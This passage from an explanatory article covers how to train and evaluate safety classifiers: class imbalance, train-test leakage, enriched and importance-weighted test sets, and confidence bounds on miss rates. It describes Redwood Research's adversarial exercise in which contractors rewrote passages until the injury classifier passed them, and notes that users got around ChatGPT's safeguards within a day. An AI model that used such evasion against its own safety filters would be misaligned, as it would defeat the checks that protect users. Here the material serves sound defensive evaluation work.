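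In theory, a developer could skip the weights and move the threshold instead. But real models have limited data and capacity, and weighting can change which distinctions they learn, so developers try several methods. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on pairs of a prompt and a chatbot's response, of which 3.66% were harmful. The methods were ordinary cross-entropy, weighted cross-entropy, oversampling (repeating harmful examples), undersampling (dropping harmless ones), a weighted form of oversampling, and focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. For each of five classifiers, they kept the method with the highest recall on a validation set and used F1 to break near-ties.

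| Classifier | Method chosen | Miss rate on the test set | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | weighted loss | 12.4% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | oversampling | 24.1% | 57.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | ordinary cross-entropy | 24.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling | 24.9% | 61.3% |
| LAYA | focal loss | 28.5% | 60.3% |

According to the paper, plain fine-tuning works badly on such unbalanced data, yet it performed best for one of the five. No method seems to be best in general. The thresholds behind these figures maximised F1, which gives no extra weight to misses, so an operator who cares more about misses would set them lower.

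What a lower threshold costs depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose that lowering it in the chatbot filter cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2% and raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 4%. The filter catches 30 more unsafe cases in a million and wrongly flags 29,970 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 999 false alarms. (With enough unsafe calibration cases, an operator can also choose the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a stated bound.)

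### Finding more unsafe examples

Annotators would have to label about a million cases from this filter's ordinary traffic to collect 1,000 unsafe training examples. Developers therefore search for unsafe examples or make them. Ovalle and colleagues combined public training sets with examples written by people and by language models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to detect injuries in stories, and searched for passages with words that suggest an injury. "Sliced" was a good sign of one if the passage also mentioned a sword and didn't mention bread. About 10% of the resulting training passages contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of randomly drawn ones.

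Adding unsafe examples to the training set changes what the classifier's scores mean. If half the training examples are unsafe, a score of 0.5 means even odds of being unsafe within that set. In use, where one case in 1,000 is unsafe, a case with the same score has only about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, even if the added examples are typical. So the threshold has to be set on a sample that resembles ordinary use.

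The added examples may also be atypical. A keyword search finds only the injuries that someone thought to search for, and a language model asked for threats will probably write the obvious ones. The classifier's mistakes are a better guide to what the training set lacks.

### Retraining on discovered misses

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, trained classifiers to judge the states of simulated machines, including a quadcopter, a helicopter and a car's powertrain. A state counted as unsafe if the machine could get from it into a forbidden condition within a set time. The labels came from a simulator or a model checker, a program that works out whether the machine can reach the forbidden condition, so the researchers could label any state without asking a person. To get enough unsafe examples, they started the simulation in a forbidden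 condition and ran it backwards.

After the first round of training, a genetic algorithm searched for states where the classifier's score differed most from the true label, repeatedly varying and recombining the best candidates it had found. The researchers added the states the classifier got wrong to the training set, retrained it, and searched again. They repeated this until the search found no more errors.

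They proved that this loop removes every miss in the long run, with probability as close to 1 as desired, under two assumptions. The first is that, in every round, the classifier correctly flags all the unsafe training examples and its false alarm rate is no higher on training examples than on new ones. The second is that the search finds a miss whenever one exists. The second assumption is extremely strong, because an empty result from such a search would already prove that the classifier had no misses. States vary continuously, so if there are any misses there are infinitely many, and an ordinary search can only sample them.

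In practice, 5 to 10 rounds brought the measured misses to zero for the quadcopter, the helicopter and a model of a nerve cell, with slightly more false alarms. For the powertrain, the search kept finding about 70 misses per round, and after 150 rounds the misses had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%. These percentages are shares of all test states, so the miss rates among unsafe states were higher. Zero misses among 10,000 test states is also a weaker result than the theorem's conclusion, which covers every state.

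### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something similar on text, where only people could supply the labels. Each example was three sentences from a piece of fan fiction, followed by a fourth written by a language model. The classifier had to flag the fourth sentence if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted as injuries. Ziegler and colleagues chose this task because ordinary people could judge it, and they hoped to reach a level of reliability that researchers had rarely studied.

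Contractors labelled 166,210 passages for the first classifier, and the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious in training. They repeated injurious passages up to five times, which seemed to help, though not by a statistically significant amount. Three rounds of hard examples followed:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would pass.
- GPT-3 paraphrased such passages, adding 12,514 examples.
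- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that suggested word changes, adding 4,904 more.

Contractors labelled these too, and found that some were not injurious. After each round the researchers trained a new classifier, removing one ordinary passage for each passage they had added so that the training set stayed the same size. They then tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new, randomly drawn passages, 2,447 of them injurious. Two people labelled each test passage, and a third settled disagreements.

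| Training data | Misses among 2,447 injurious passages | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary passages | 2 | 25.5% |
| + handwritten examples | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% |

The impressive miss rate of about 0.1% came mostly from the low threshold. The classifiers flagged anything that scored above roughly 0.002, and so rejected a quarter of harmless passages. Redwood could accept this because the language model wrote another sentence whenever one was rejected, and human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. In the chatbot filter, the same false alarm rate would stop about 250,000 of every million harmless messages.

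Cross-entropy isn't designed for very low classification thresholds. The loss falls by the same amount when an injurious passage's score rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%. If the threshold is 2%, only the first change affects the classification. Ziegler and colleagues tried several other loss functions for this reason, but the resulting classifiers behaved almost identically.

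The hard examples made no measurable difference on ordinary passages, where the best and worst classifiers were one miss apart. Together, the four classifiers missed four different passages, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, someone tells a character that he hadn't looked so good the last time they met. The test labellers had no "unsure" option for such ambiguous cases because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company.

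Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a rewrite that the classifier missed. A miss rate on these hardest cases would have been meaningless, because contractors could submit a rewrite only if the classifier under attack passed it. Contractors needed 13 minutes per miss against the first classifier and 26 against the last when they used the tool, and 20 and 44 minutes when they didn't. The later classifiers also caught more of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones. But after about an hour with the tool, one researcher produced a passage that passed even though a character unambiguously dies in it.

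Redwood later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. The team had aimed for a filter that never passed an injury as far as anyone could tell, and said it had fallen well short. Misses still turned up in random samples, and the extra training had not made them rarer. A follow-up check showed that the classifier had hardly learned from the hard examples. With the threshold at 0.5, it passed more than 99% of the rewrites held back for validation, most of which were injurious. The first assumption in Phan and colleagues' proof, that the classifier learns every miss it is given, evidently can't be taken for granted.

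The team also suspected that the doubled search time came largely from the classifier recognising the style of the rewrites. The team blamed some of its own choices, such as using small models and updating the classifier only once while contractors collected the rewrites, and didn't regard the project as evidence against the method. That seems fair, but a longer search time against one kind of attack is weak evidence about other kinds.

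### Labelled examples or a written policy

A developer can also skip this training and give a general language model a written safety policy. OpenAI released two models for this purpose in October 2025. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, slightly more than the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. The report also says that classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, but it gives no figures for that comparison.

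Such models are also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal version should assess. The larger model never assesses content that a small classifier wrongly screens out, so validating only the larger model would leave out those misses.

Ovalle and colleagues (2026) trained Iris Content Guard on 60,361 labelled records, plus 106,978 unlabelled ones that a larger model had scored. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models, given the same policy in writing, scored more than 10 F1 points lower on requests and on responses. However, that comparison used Reflection's own test, which was built around the policy its classifier had learned. On ten public test sets, filtered to agree with that policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris Content Guard. Reasoning models also tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard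 to adjust the threshold.

Simple tasks need far fewer labels. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), the best of the trained classifiers matched a prompted model with about 9 labels per class for sorting bank customers' questions, 95 for tweets and 500 for consumer complaints. For a safety classifier, unsafe examples are harder to collect. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 500 of them by random sampling would still mean labelling about half a million cases.

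A trained classifier also performs poorly when the policy changes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky. Even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Gemini 3.5, the best model tested, did about equally well with written rules (0.60) and with example decisions in the prompt (0.59), and missed a third of the unsafe posts either way. These figures are rough because only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts were unsafe.

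Some developers try to combine the advantages of both approaches. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on deliberately contradictory examples so that it learns to interpret a policy instead of memorising one. *Case as Judge* (2026) classifies new content by comparing it with stored, labelled cases, so a new policy doesn't require retraining. In the paper's own test, this method missed 7.8% of violent content, compared with 14.1% for a fine-tuned model.

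A classifier with a written policy still needs labelled examples, because the policy's wording has unpredictable effects. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules improved every model they tested, but in *BELLS-O* (2026), three of four models did worse with a prompt that listed the categories of harm than with a one-line question. Models can also make systematic errors that no rule covers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the definitions that human raters had used for news comments. The model flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. An operator would discover such an error only by comparing the model's verdicts with human labels.

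### Keeping training, calibration and test sets apart

Developers can use the calibration set to choose between versions of a classifier as well as to set the threshold. They should not use the test set until they have made all these choices. Some methods deliberately include test data in training, and then need a separate argument to justify their error figures. Information can leak from one set to another even when no example appears in both.

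The simplest problem is near-duplicates split between the training and evaluation data. Mishra and colleagues had seven language models answer each of about 6,000 prompts, and put all seven answers to a prompt in the same set. If they had divided the 41,944 answers at random, nearly every test answer would have shared its prompt with a training answer. Paraphrases, and pairs of examples that differ in one detail, also need to be kept together. Redwood trained on 15 rewrites of passages from its validation set because of a software bug, although correcting this did not change any of its choices.

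Shared templates and sources are harder to spot. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, every prompt from one source was malicious and every prompt from another was harmless, so a classifier that judged prompts alone could score well by recognising their source. A random split would not reveal this, because both sources would also appear in the test set. Mo and colleagues therefore held back two of their nine sources. On a random 20% of the data from the other seven, the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-4B had an F1 of 91.4% and Llama Guard 3 8B had 90.5%. On the two new sources, Qwen3Guard-4B fell to 46.4% and Llama Guard to 66.1%. Some of the fall may reflect a different share of unsafe cases, which affects F1, but that can't explain why Qwen3Guard-4B went from scoring slightly higher than Llama Guard to scoring much lower.

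When the same people label the training and test sets, the test can miss mistakes the classifier learned from them. Redwood used the same pool of contractors for both sets, and 25 people supplied more than 95% of the labels. Test labels from people who didn't label the training set are a better check.

An existing classifier may have been trained on the test examples before they were set aside for testing. Of the seven classifiers that Yue compared with language models, three were trained at least partly on labels from the same collection of news comments as the test data. The paper marks these three in its tables, so readers can discount their results.

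Finally, developers can underestimate a classifier's miss rate if they use the same test set to choose the classifier and to measure it. Suppose they train 25 classifiers that all have a true miss rate of 5%, and test each on the same 200 unsafe cases. On average, a classifier misses 10. If their errors are unrelated, the best scorer misses only four or five, so the developers report a miss rate of about 2% even though its true rate is still 5%. Real classifiers tend to miss the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 versions of each classifier, but they chose between them before measuring the misses on fresh passages.

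Choosing a threshold on the test set has the same effect on a smaller scale. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold on the same items they used to report how much it caught at a 5% false alarm rate. The bias is probably slight, because they chose only one number per model and the test set was large, and it applies to every model they compared. Still, an operator who reuses that threshold can't count on a 5% false alarm rate with new messages.

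## Choosing the test cases

An evaluator may want to know how often the classifier will fail in use, or whether it fails at all on a particular kind of case, such as threats written in slang. These questions need different test sets. To estimate a frequency, the evaluator has to sample cases at random from real use, with known probabilities. Such a sample will almost never include a failure that occurs once in ten million messages. A tester who deliberately writes unusual threats might find that failure in an afternoon, but the number of failures found this way depends on the tester's skill and patience, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier will meet such messages.

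### A random sample of real use

The simplest design is to draw cases at random from the logs and label all of them. In the running example, one message in 1,000 is unsafe, and the chatbot filter misses 5% of unsafe messages and flags 1% of safe ones. A random sample of 10,000 messages contains about 100 false alarms, which is enough to estimate the false alarm rate quite well. But it contains only about ten unsafe messages and, on average, 0.5 misses. In about three out of five such samples, the evaluator would see no misses.

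In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) show how much labelling a random sample can take. They drew 20,000 tweets from a single day for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label every tweet. This took 720,000 labels, and on average 0.7% of the tweets were labelled hateful. In the Kenyan sample the share was 0.2%, or about 40 tweets.

### Adding unsafe cases

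Most evaluators avoid this expense by adding unsafe cases until they make up a large part of the test set. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes the trade-off: random sampling is representative but very inefficient, while selective collection saves money and produces a biased benchmark. Enrichment always changes precision, even if the classifier behaves exactly as it does in use. With prevalence π, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

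precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this to the chatbot filter, with its two error rates unchanged.

| Prevalence | Precision | Unsafe share among passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.0% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 0.051% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.0051% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.0005% |

If a classifier flags 95% of unsafe cases and 1% of safe ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a case is unsafe by 95. On a test set where half the cases are unsafe, the odds that a flagged case is unsafe are 95 to 1. If only 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe in use, those odds are about 1 to 10.5.

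Real test sets often differ this much from actual use. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of English hate-speech datasets. A classifier with the chatbot filter's error rates would have a precision of 98% on those datasets and 13% on the tweets.

Li and colleagues built *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 agent records, of which 497 are unsafe. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 68.5% on this set. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 2% if only 1% of the records were unsafe. Li and colleagues say the benchmark tests models that judge agents and doesn't measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

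An evaluator can use the formula to convert precision from one prevalence to another, but must know the prevalence in deployment, which they can't estimate from the enriched set.

### When the error rates carry over

The table holds the miss rate and the false alarm rate constant. This is justified, whatever the proportions of safe and unsafe test cases, if each group is drawn at random from the cases of that kind that occur in use. In practice, evaluators usually get their extra unsafe cases from somewhere else, such as a public dataset, a keyword search or a language model.

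Suppose that 800 of the chatbot filter's 1,000 unsafe messages are openly worded and 200 are veiled. The filter misses 16 of the open ones (2%) and 34 of the veiled ones (17%), for a total of 50 (5%). Its miss rate would be 2.75% on a test set where 95% of the unsafe messages are openly worded, and 9.5% on one with equal numbers of each. An evaluator who knows how common each kind is in actual use can correct for this by weighting the two rates, since 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. But this requires the evaluator to have thought of separating the two kinds and to have labelled enough veiled messages to measure the 17%.

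Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test misses 3% of infections and raises false alarms in 3% of the others. In a second study, of the general population, it misses 28% of infections and raises false alarms in 8% of uninfected people. If one patient in ten is infected, a positive result means a 50% chance of infection, but a doctor who trusted the first study would think it was 78%.

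A diagnostic test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the boundary between sick and well. The first study included few such people because it took its patients from a clearly ill group and a group with unrelated complaints. A safety test set that combines blatant threats with cooking questions has the same fault.

A review of 23 meta-analyses, which Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, found a significant link between prevalence and error rates in only about a third of them. A safety classifier's error rate can differ greatly between test sets. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, but 96.2% of the unsafe agent records in *ATBench*. It was built to moderate conversations, and many of those records are unsafe because of what an agent did with a tool.

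False alarm rates also depend on the kind of safe case. Tonneau and colleagues found that tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets scored highest by the best classifier for each sample. Across all the models, average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds) fell from 87.2% on a suite of tests written to probe known difficulties to 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some of that drop is due to prevalence, because random scoring would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets, which was 0.7% in the random sample. The offensive tweets account for part of the rest.

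### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

An evaluator can label a larger share of suspicious cases than of others and still estimate error rates in real use, as long as they know each case's chance of being chosen. This is especially useful for estimating the miss rate, which depends on finding unsafe cases among those the classifier passed.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this problem because EU law requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate the second figure without labelling everything, they used stratified sampling. A separate classifier scored the comments that the filter had passed,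 and they divided these into bins by score. They then labelled a random sample from each bin and added up the results:

estimated misses = sum over bins of (cases in the bin × share of the bin's sample that is unsafe)

If the classifier that scores the examples is poor, this estimate is less precise but not biased, because people supply all the labels. Wei and colleagues recommend using bins of equal size and labelling a small pilot sample from each to decide where further labels are most useful. In their simulation, the best settings needed up to 50% fewer labels than simple random sampling. For comments on six Reddit communities, the reduction was between 15% and 42%.

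The chatbot filter passes 989,060 messages, 50 of which are unsafe. Suppose 30 of these misses are among the 30,000 passed messages with the highest scores, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 959,060. With 10,000 labels, a simple random sample of passed messages estimates the number of misses with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 70. Sampling the two groups separately, with the best split of labels between them, reduces this to 53. That split is about 1,800 labels for the high-scoring group and 8,200 for the rest, because the low-scoring group is 32 times as large and contributes most of the uncertainty.

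Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. Let qᵢ be the probability that a single draw picks case i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the case is a miss and 0 otherwise. After n draws,

estimated misses = (1/n) × sum of zᵢ/qᵢ over the cases drawn

A case that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. This makes the estimated number of misses right on average, whatever probabilities the evaluator chooses, as long as every case that might be a miss could be drawn. Dividing this estimate by the number of passes gives the share of passes that are unsafe.

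The table shows 10,000 draws from the chatbot filter's passes, with different preferences for the high-scoring group.

| How much likelier a high-scoring pass is to be drawn | Misses found, on average | What a high-scoring miss counts for | What a low-scoring miss counts for | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally likely | 0.5 | 99 | 99 | 70 |
| 7 times | 2.0 | 17 | 117 | 53 |
| 100 times | 7.6 | 4 | 396 | 90 |

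With the strongest preference, the evaluator finds 15 times as many misses as with a simple random sample, but the estimate gets worse. The sample usually includes no low-scoring misses, so the estimate comes out too low. About one time in 20, the sample does include one, which adds 396 to an estimate that should be 50. The number of misses found is therefore a poor measure of how good the sample is.

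Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of being selected rises with its number of views and its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The system adds a small constant to each score so that even items with very low scores can be selected, and it gives new items without a score the day's median. The scores are never used as labels. For three policies, this method produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

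To track the precision lost to uneven weights, Dobi and colleagues also report the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the last row of the table it is about 2,600, although the evaluator has paid for 10,000 labels. When Pinterest changes the model that supplies the scores, the team runs the estimate with both the old and new scores. If the two results differ by more than sampling error, something is wrong with the sampling.

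Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested how much these methods help when the scores are unreliable. On a small breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling at estimating the overall error rate, but importance sampling within strata did as well as random sampling would have with about 65% more labels. On a set of handwritten digits, however, importance sampling alone clearly beat importance sampling within strata.

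These methods get more information from each label, but they still require many labels. Even in the best row of the table, the estimate of 50 misses has a standard error of 53. Meta publishes prevalence figures for its own platforms, but gives only an upper limit for violations that people rarely view.

Evaluators sometimes label only the cases near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain. This helps them predict the effect of a small change in the threshold, but it gives a poor estimate of the miss rate. An evaluator who labelled only the chatbot filter's 30,000 highest-scoring passes would know of 980 unsafe messages, 30 of them misses, and would report a miss rate of 3.1% instead of 5%. The filter scored the other 20 misses as clearly safe, so a small change in the threshold would not catch them.

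### Cases found by an earlier classifier

An operator replacing an old filter can take unsafe test cases from the messages that the filter flagged and reviewers confirmed as unsafe. These messages are real and already labelled, but they exclude everything the old filter missed.

Suppose the operator is replacing the chatbot filter, which caught 950 of the 1,000 unsafe messages. The new filter misses 40 of the 1,000, including 30 of the 50 that the old one missed. When the operator tests the new filter on only the 950 messages the old one caught, it misses ten, a rate of 1.1%. Its true miss rate is 4%, only slightly better than the old filter's 5%. The test underestimates the miss rate because the two filters miss many of the same messages, which is likely when filters are trained on similar data or adapted from similar language models. If their errors were unrelated, the test would have given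 about the right answer.

Choosing only the old filter's mistakes as test cases creates the opposite problem. On the 50 unsafe messages that the old filter missed, its miss rate is 100% by construction, and the new filter's is 60%. Neither rate measures how the filters perform in use, and the comparison leaves out the ten unsafe messages that only the new filter misses.

Filtering a benchmark for quality can introduce this bias. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process video can warn of an accident before it happens. To leave out accidents that nobody could have predicted or prevented, they kept a clip only if Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both classified it as suitable. This step removed about 70% of the candidates before any human reviewed them. Many of the rejected clips were probably unsuitable, but others may have shown dangers that one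 of the models failed to detect. Those clips would have been valuable test cases, because some of the 13 models tested later came from the Qwen and Gemini families. Zhao and colleagues could have estimated the loss by having people review a random sample of the rejected clips.

The models still did badly. None gave a correctly timed first warning that identified the right danger in more than 20% of the risky videos. So the filtering doesn't undermine the paper's main conclusion, but a future model that scores well on the benchmark might miss many of the dangers the filter removed.

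Medical regulators have faced the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans, allows developers to add diseased cases and especially difficult cases, but warns that the difficult ones introduce bias. It advises against choosing cases based on how the software performs on them.

### Covering scenarios and subgroups

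A random sample contains mostly common situations, and an enriched set contains whatever its sources supplied. Safety engineers traditionally start from a list of scenarios instead. In the talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) describes how they define the conditions in which a system will operate, divide them into scenarios and analyse the hazards of each. Machine-learning developers more often collect whatever data is available. Statistical guarantees of good performance then apply only to cases drawn from the same source. If the system in use mostly encounters cases that the data covers poorly, its errors on them can be arbitrarily large. Dietterich wants developers to deliberately collect training data for every scenario, and they can use the same list to plan a test set.

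To build *ATBench*, Li and colleagues listed eight sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and ten kinds of harm, and had a program generate records to cover them. The program also wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same situation, so a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising risky topics. In some records, a danger introduced early takes effect only several steps later. A random sample of agent logs might contain very few such records.

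A test like this can give a separate miss rate for each type of hazard, but the evaluator also needs to know how common each type is to calculate an overall miss rate for real use. The test also can't cover hazards that nobody listed. This is a serious limitation for general-purpose chatbots, which, as Dietterich points out, have no defined range of operating conditions.

Even a long list of scenarios is of little use if each contains only a few unsafe cases. The three lists in *ATBench* allow 1,120 combinations, but the set has only 497 unsafe records, so most combinations can't appear at all. Taken separately, the 14 ways of failing have about 35 records each on average, and a single extra miss among 35 raises the measured rate by almost three percentage points. (How many unsafe cases a given bound on the miss rate requires is a separate calculation.)

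An overall miss rate can hide a complete failure on one type of hazard. Suppose 40 of the chatbot filter's 1,000 unsafe messages concern a single hazard. If the filter misses all 40 but only ten of the other 960, its overall miss rate is 5%.

Groups differ in how many of their cases are unsafe, so drawing the same number of cases from each can still leave too few unsafe cases from some. Tonneau and colleagues took 20,000 tweets from each country they studied. About 340 of the Indian tweets (1.7%) were hateful, compared with about 40 of the Kenyan ones. Religious hate made up 41% of the hateful tweets from India but didn't occur in the Kenyan sample, so that sample can't be used to test whether a classifier would detect it in Kenya. US rules for the scan-reading software require enough cases from each important group of patients to estimate performance for that group, with a confidence interval.

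Safe test cases need to be chosen as carefully as risky ones. *PaSBench-Video* has risky videos from driving, daily life, healthcare and industry, but all 259 of its harmless videos come from driving, homes and general surveillance. It therefore can't measure false alarms in healthcare or industry. Zhao and colleagues also removed harmless clips that contained even a marginal sign of danger, to avoid wrong labels. That was reasonable, but false alarms are most likely on such clips, so the false alarm rate in use is probably higher than the measured one.

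### Searching for failures

An evaluator who wants to know whether a failure exists can use a program to search for it, as Phan and colleagues did with their genetic algorithm. One confirmed miss shows that the failure exists. The share of misses among the cases tried is a poor estimate of how often the classifier misses in general, because the search is designed to find misses.

A search for misses that finds none is much harder to interpret than one that finds some. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, and that users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper, which argues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks verification methods from 0 to 10 by how much assurance each would give. The scale was meant for whole AI systems, but it also helps in judging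 what a classifier's test cases can establish. The right-hand column below applies it to a search that finds no misses.

| Level | Method | What finding no misses would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative assessment | Nothing |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | The classifier caught the cases that somebody thought of |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | The same, in a form that others can check and compare |
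| 3 | Property-based tests, which fill in a template at random | It caught a sample of the cases that the template can produce |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, in which a program uses the classifier's outputs to choose new inputs | One search program failed to find a miss |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the classifier's internal states | A better-informed program failed to find one |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | Nothing definite after any finite time |
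| 7 | The same, starting where failures seem most likely | Still nothing definite, though likely failures would have appeared early |
| 8 | A search with a formula for how much it has not yet covered | Any misses lie in a remainder of known size |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | Misses are no more probable than the limit, if the model of the world is right |
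| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | The same, and people can confirm it themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 sufficient for strong guarantees. Nearly all published tests of safety classifiers are at levels 1 to 5.

A random sample of real use is hard to place on this scale, because the scale ranks methods mainly by how much of the space of possible inputs they cover, whereas a random sample measures how often failures occur among the inputs that people actually send. A method can therefore rank higher and still provide less information about the miss rate. Unlike fuzzing, a random sample can give a numerical upper limit on the miss rate, but the limit holds only with a stated level of confidence, and only while the cases in use resemble those in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has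 covered a million miles safely. Its record would become a poor guide to its future safety if human drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

Reaching level 8 is particularly hard for a text classifier. Covering the possible inputs helps only if the evaluator can tell which are unsafe. Phan and colleagues could compute that for any state of their machines, but for messages to a chatbot, the evaluator must rely on annotators' judgement. Annotators can label perhaps a million messages, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words.

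## How many unsafe test cases are needed to bound the miss rate

The number of misses in a test depends partly on luck. A classifier that misses 5% of unsafe cases will catch every one in a test of 20 unsafe cases more than a third of the time. Evaluators therefore report an upper bound on the miss rate as well as the measured rate. The number of unsafe cases in the test determines how tight that bound can be, and adding safe cases doesn't tighten it.

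### When the classifier misses nothing

Suppose a test contains n unsafe cases, drawn independently from those that occur in use, and the true miss rate is m. The classifier catches them all with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. If that happens, the evaluator can reject every value of m that gave this result less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of language models.

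| Unsafe cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true miss rate is above 1%, a test with 299 unsafe cases has a less than 5% chance of finding no misses. It doesn't mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what was known before the test.

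In the running example, one message in 1,000 is unsafe, so an evaluator who samples at random must label about 299,000 messages to find 299 unsafe ones, and about three million to find 2,995. The number found varies by chance, so labelling 330,000 would be safer for the smaller test. If the filter catches all ten unsafe messages in a random sample of 10,000, its miss rate could still be 26%.

Public test sets are small by this standard. Kaur reviewed eight that developers use to test language models, and the largest had 2,100 items, too few to support an upper bound of 0.1% even with a perfect result. Bounding the miss rate separately for each kind of hazard takes even more cases. The agent benchmark *ATBench* has about 35 unsafe records for each of its 14 failure modes. A classifier that caught all 35 records for one mode could still miss up to 8% of such cases, at 95% confidence. For 95%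 confidence in all 14 bounds at once, each bound rises to about 15%.

A test that allows no misses also often fails good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit of 1%, would pass a test of 299 unsafe cases only 22% of the time. It would pass more often if the test were larger and allowed a few misses.

### When it misses some

The standard method for a test with misses is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the classifier misses x of n unsafe cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is the largest miss rate at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of at least 2.5%. The lower end is the smallest rate at which x or more would have that probability. Statistical software gets both ends from the Beta distribution:

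- lower end: the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
- upper end: the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same interval to check a neural network's confidence scores. It sorts labelled cases into bins by score and calculates an interval for how often the network is right in each bin.

The table shows the interval for four tests with the same measured miss rate of 5%.

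| Misses / unsafe cases | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 / 20 | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 5 / 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 / 200 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 50 / 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

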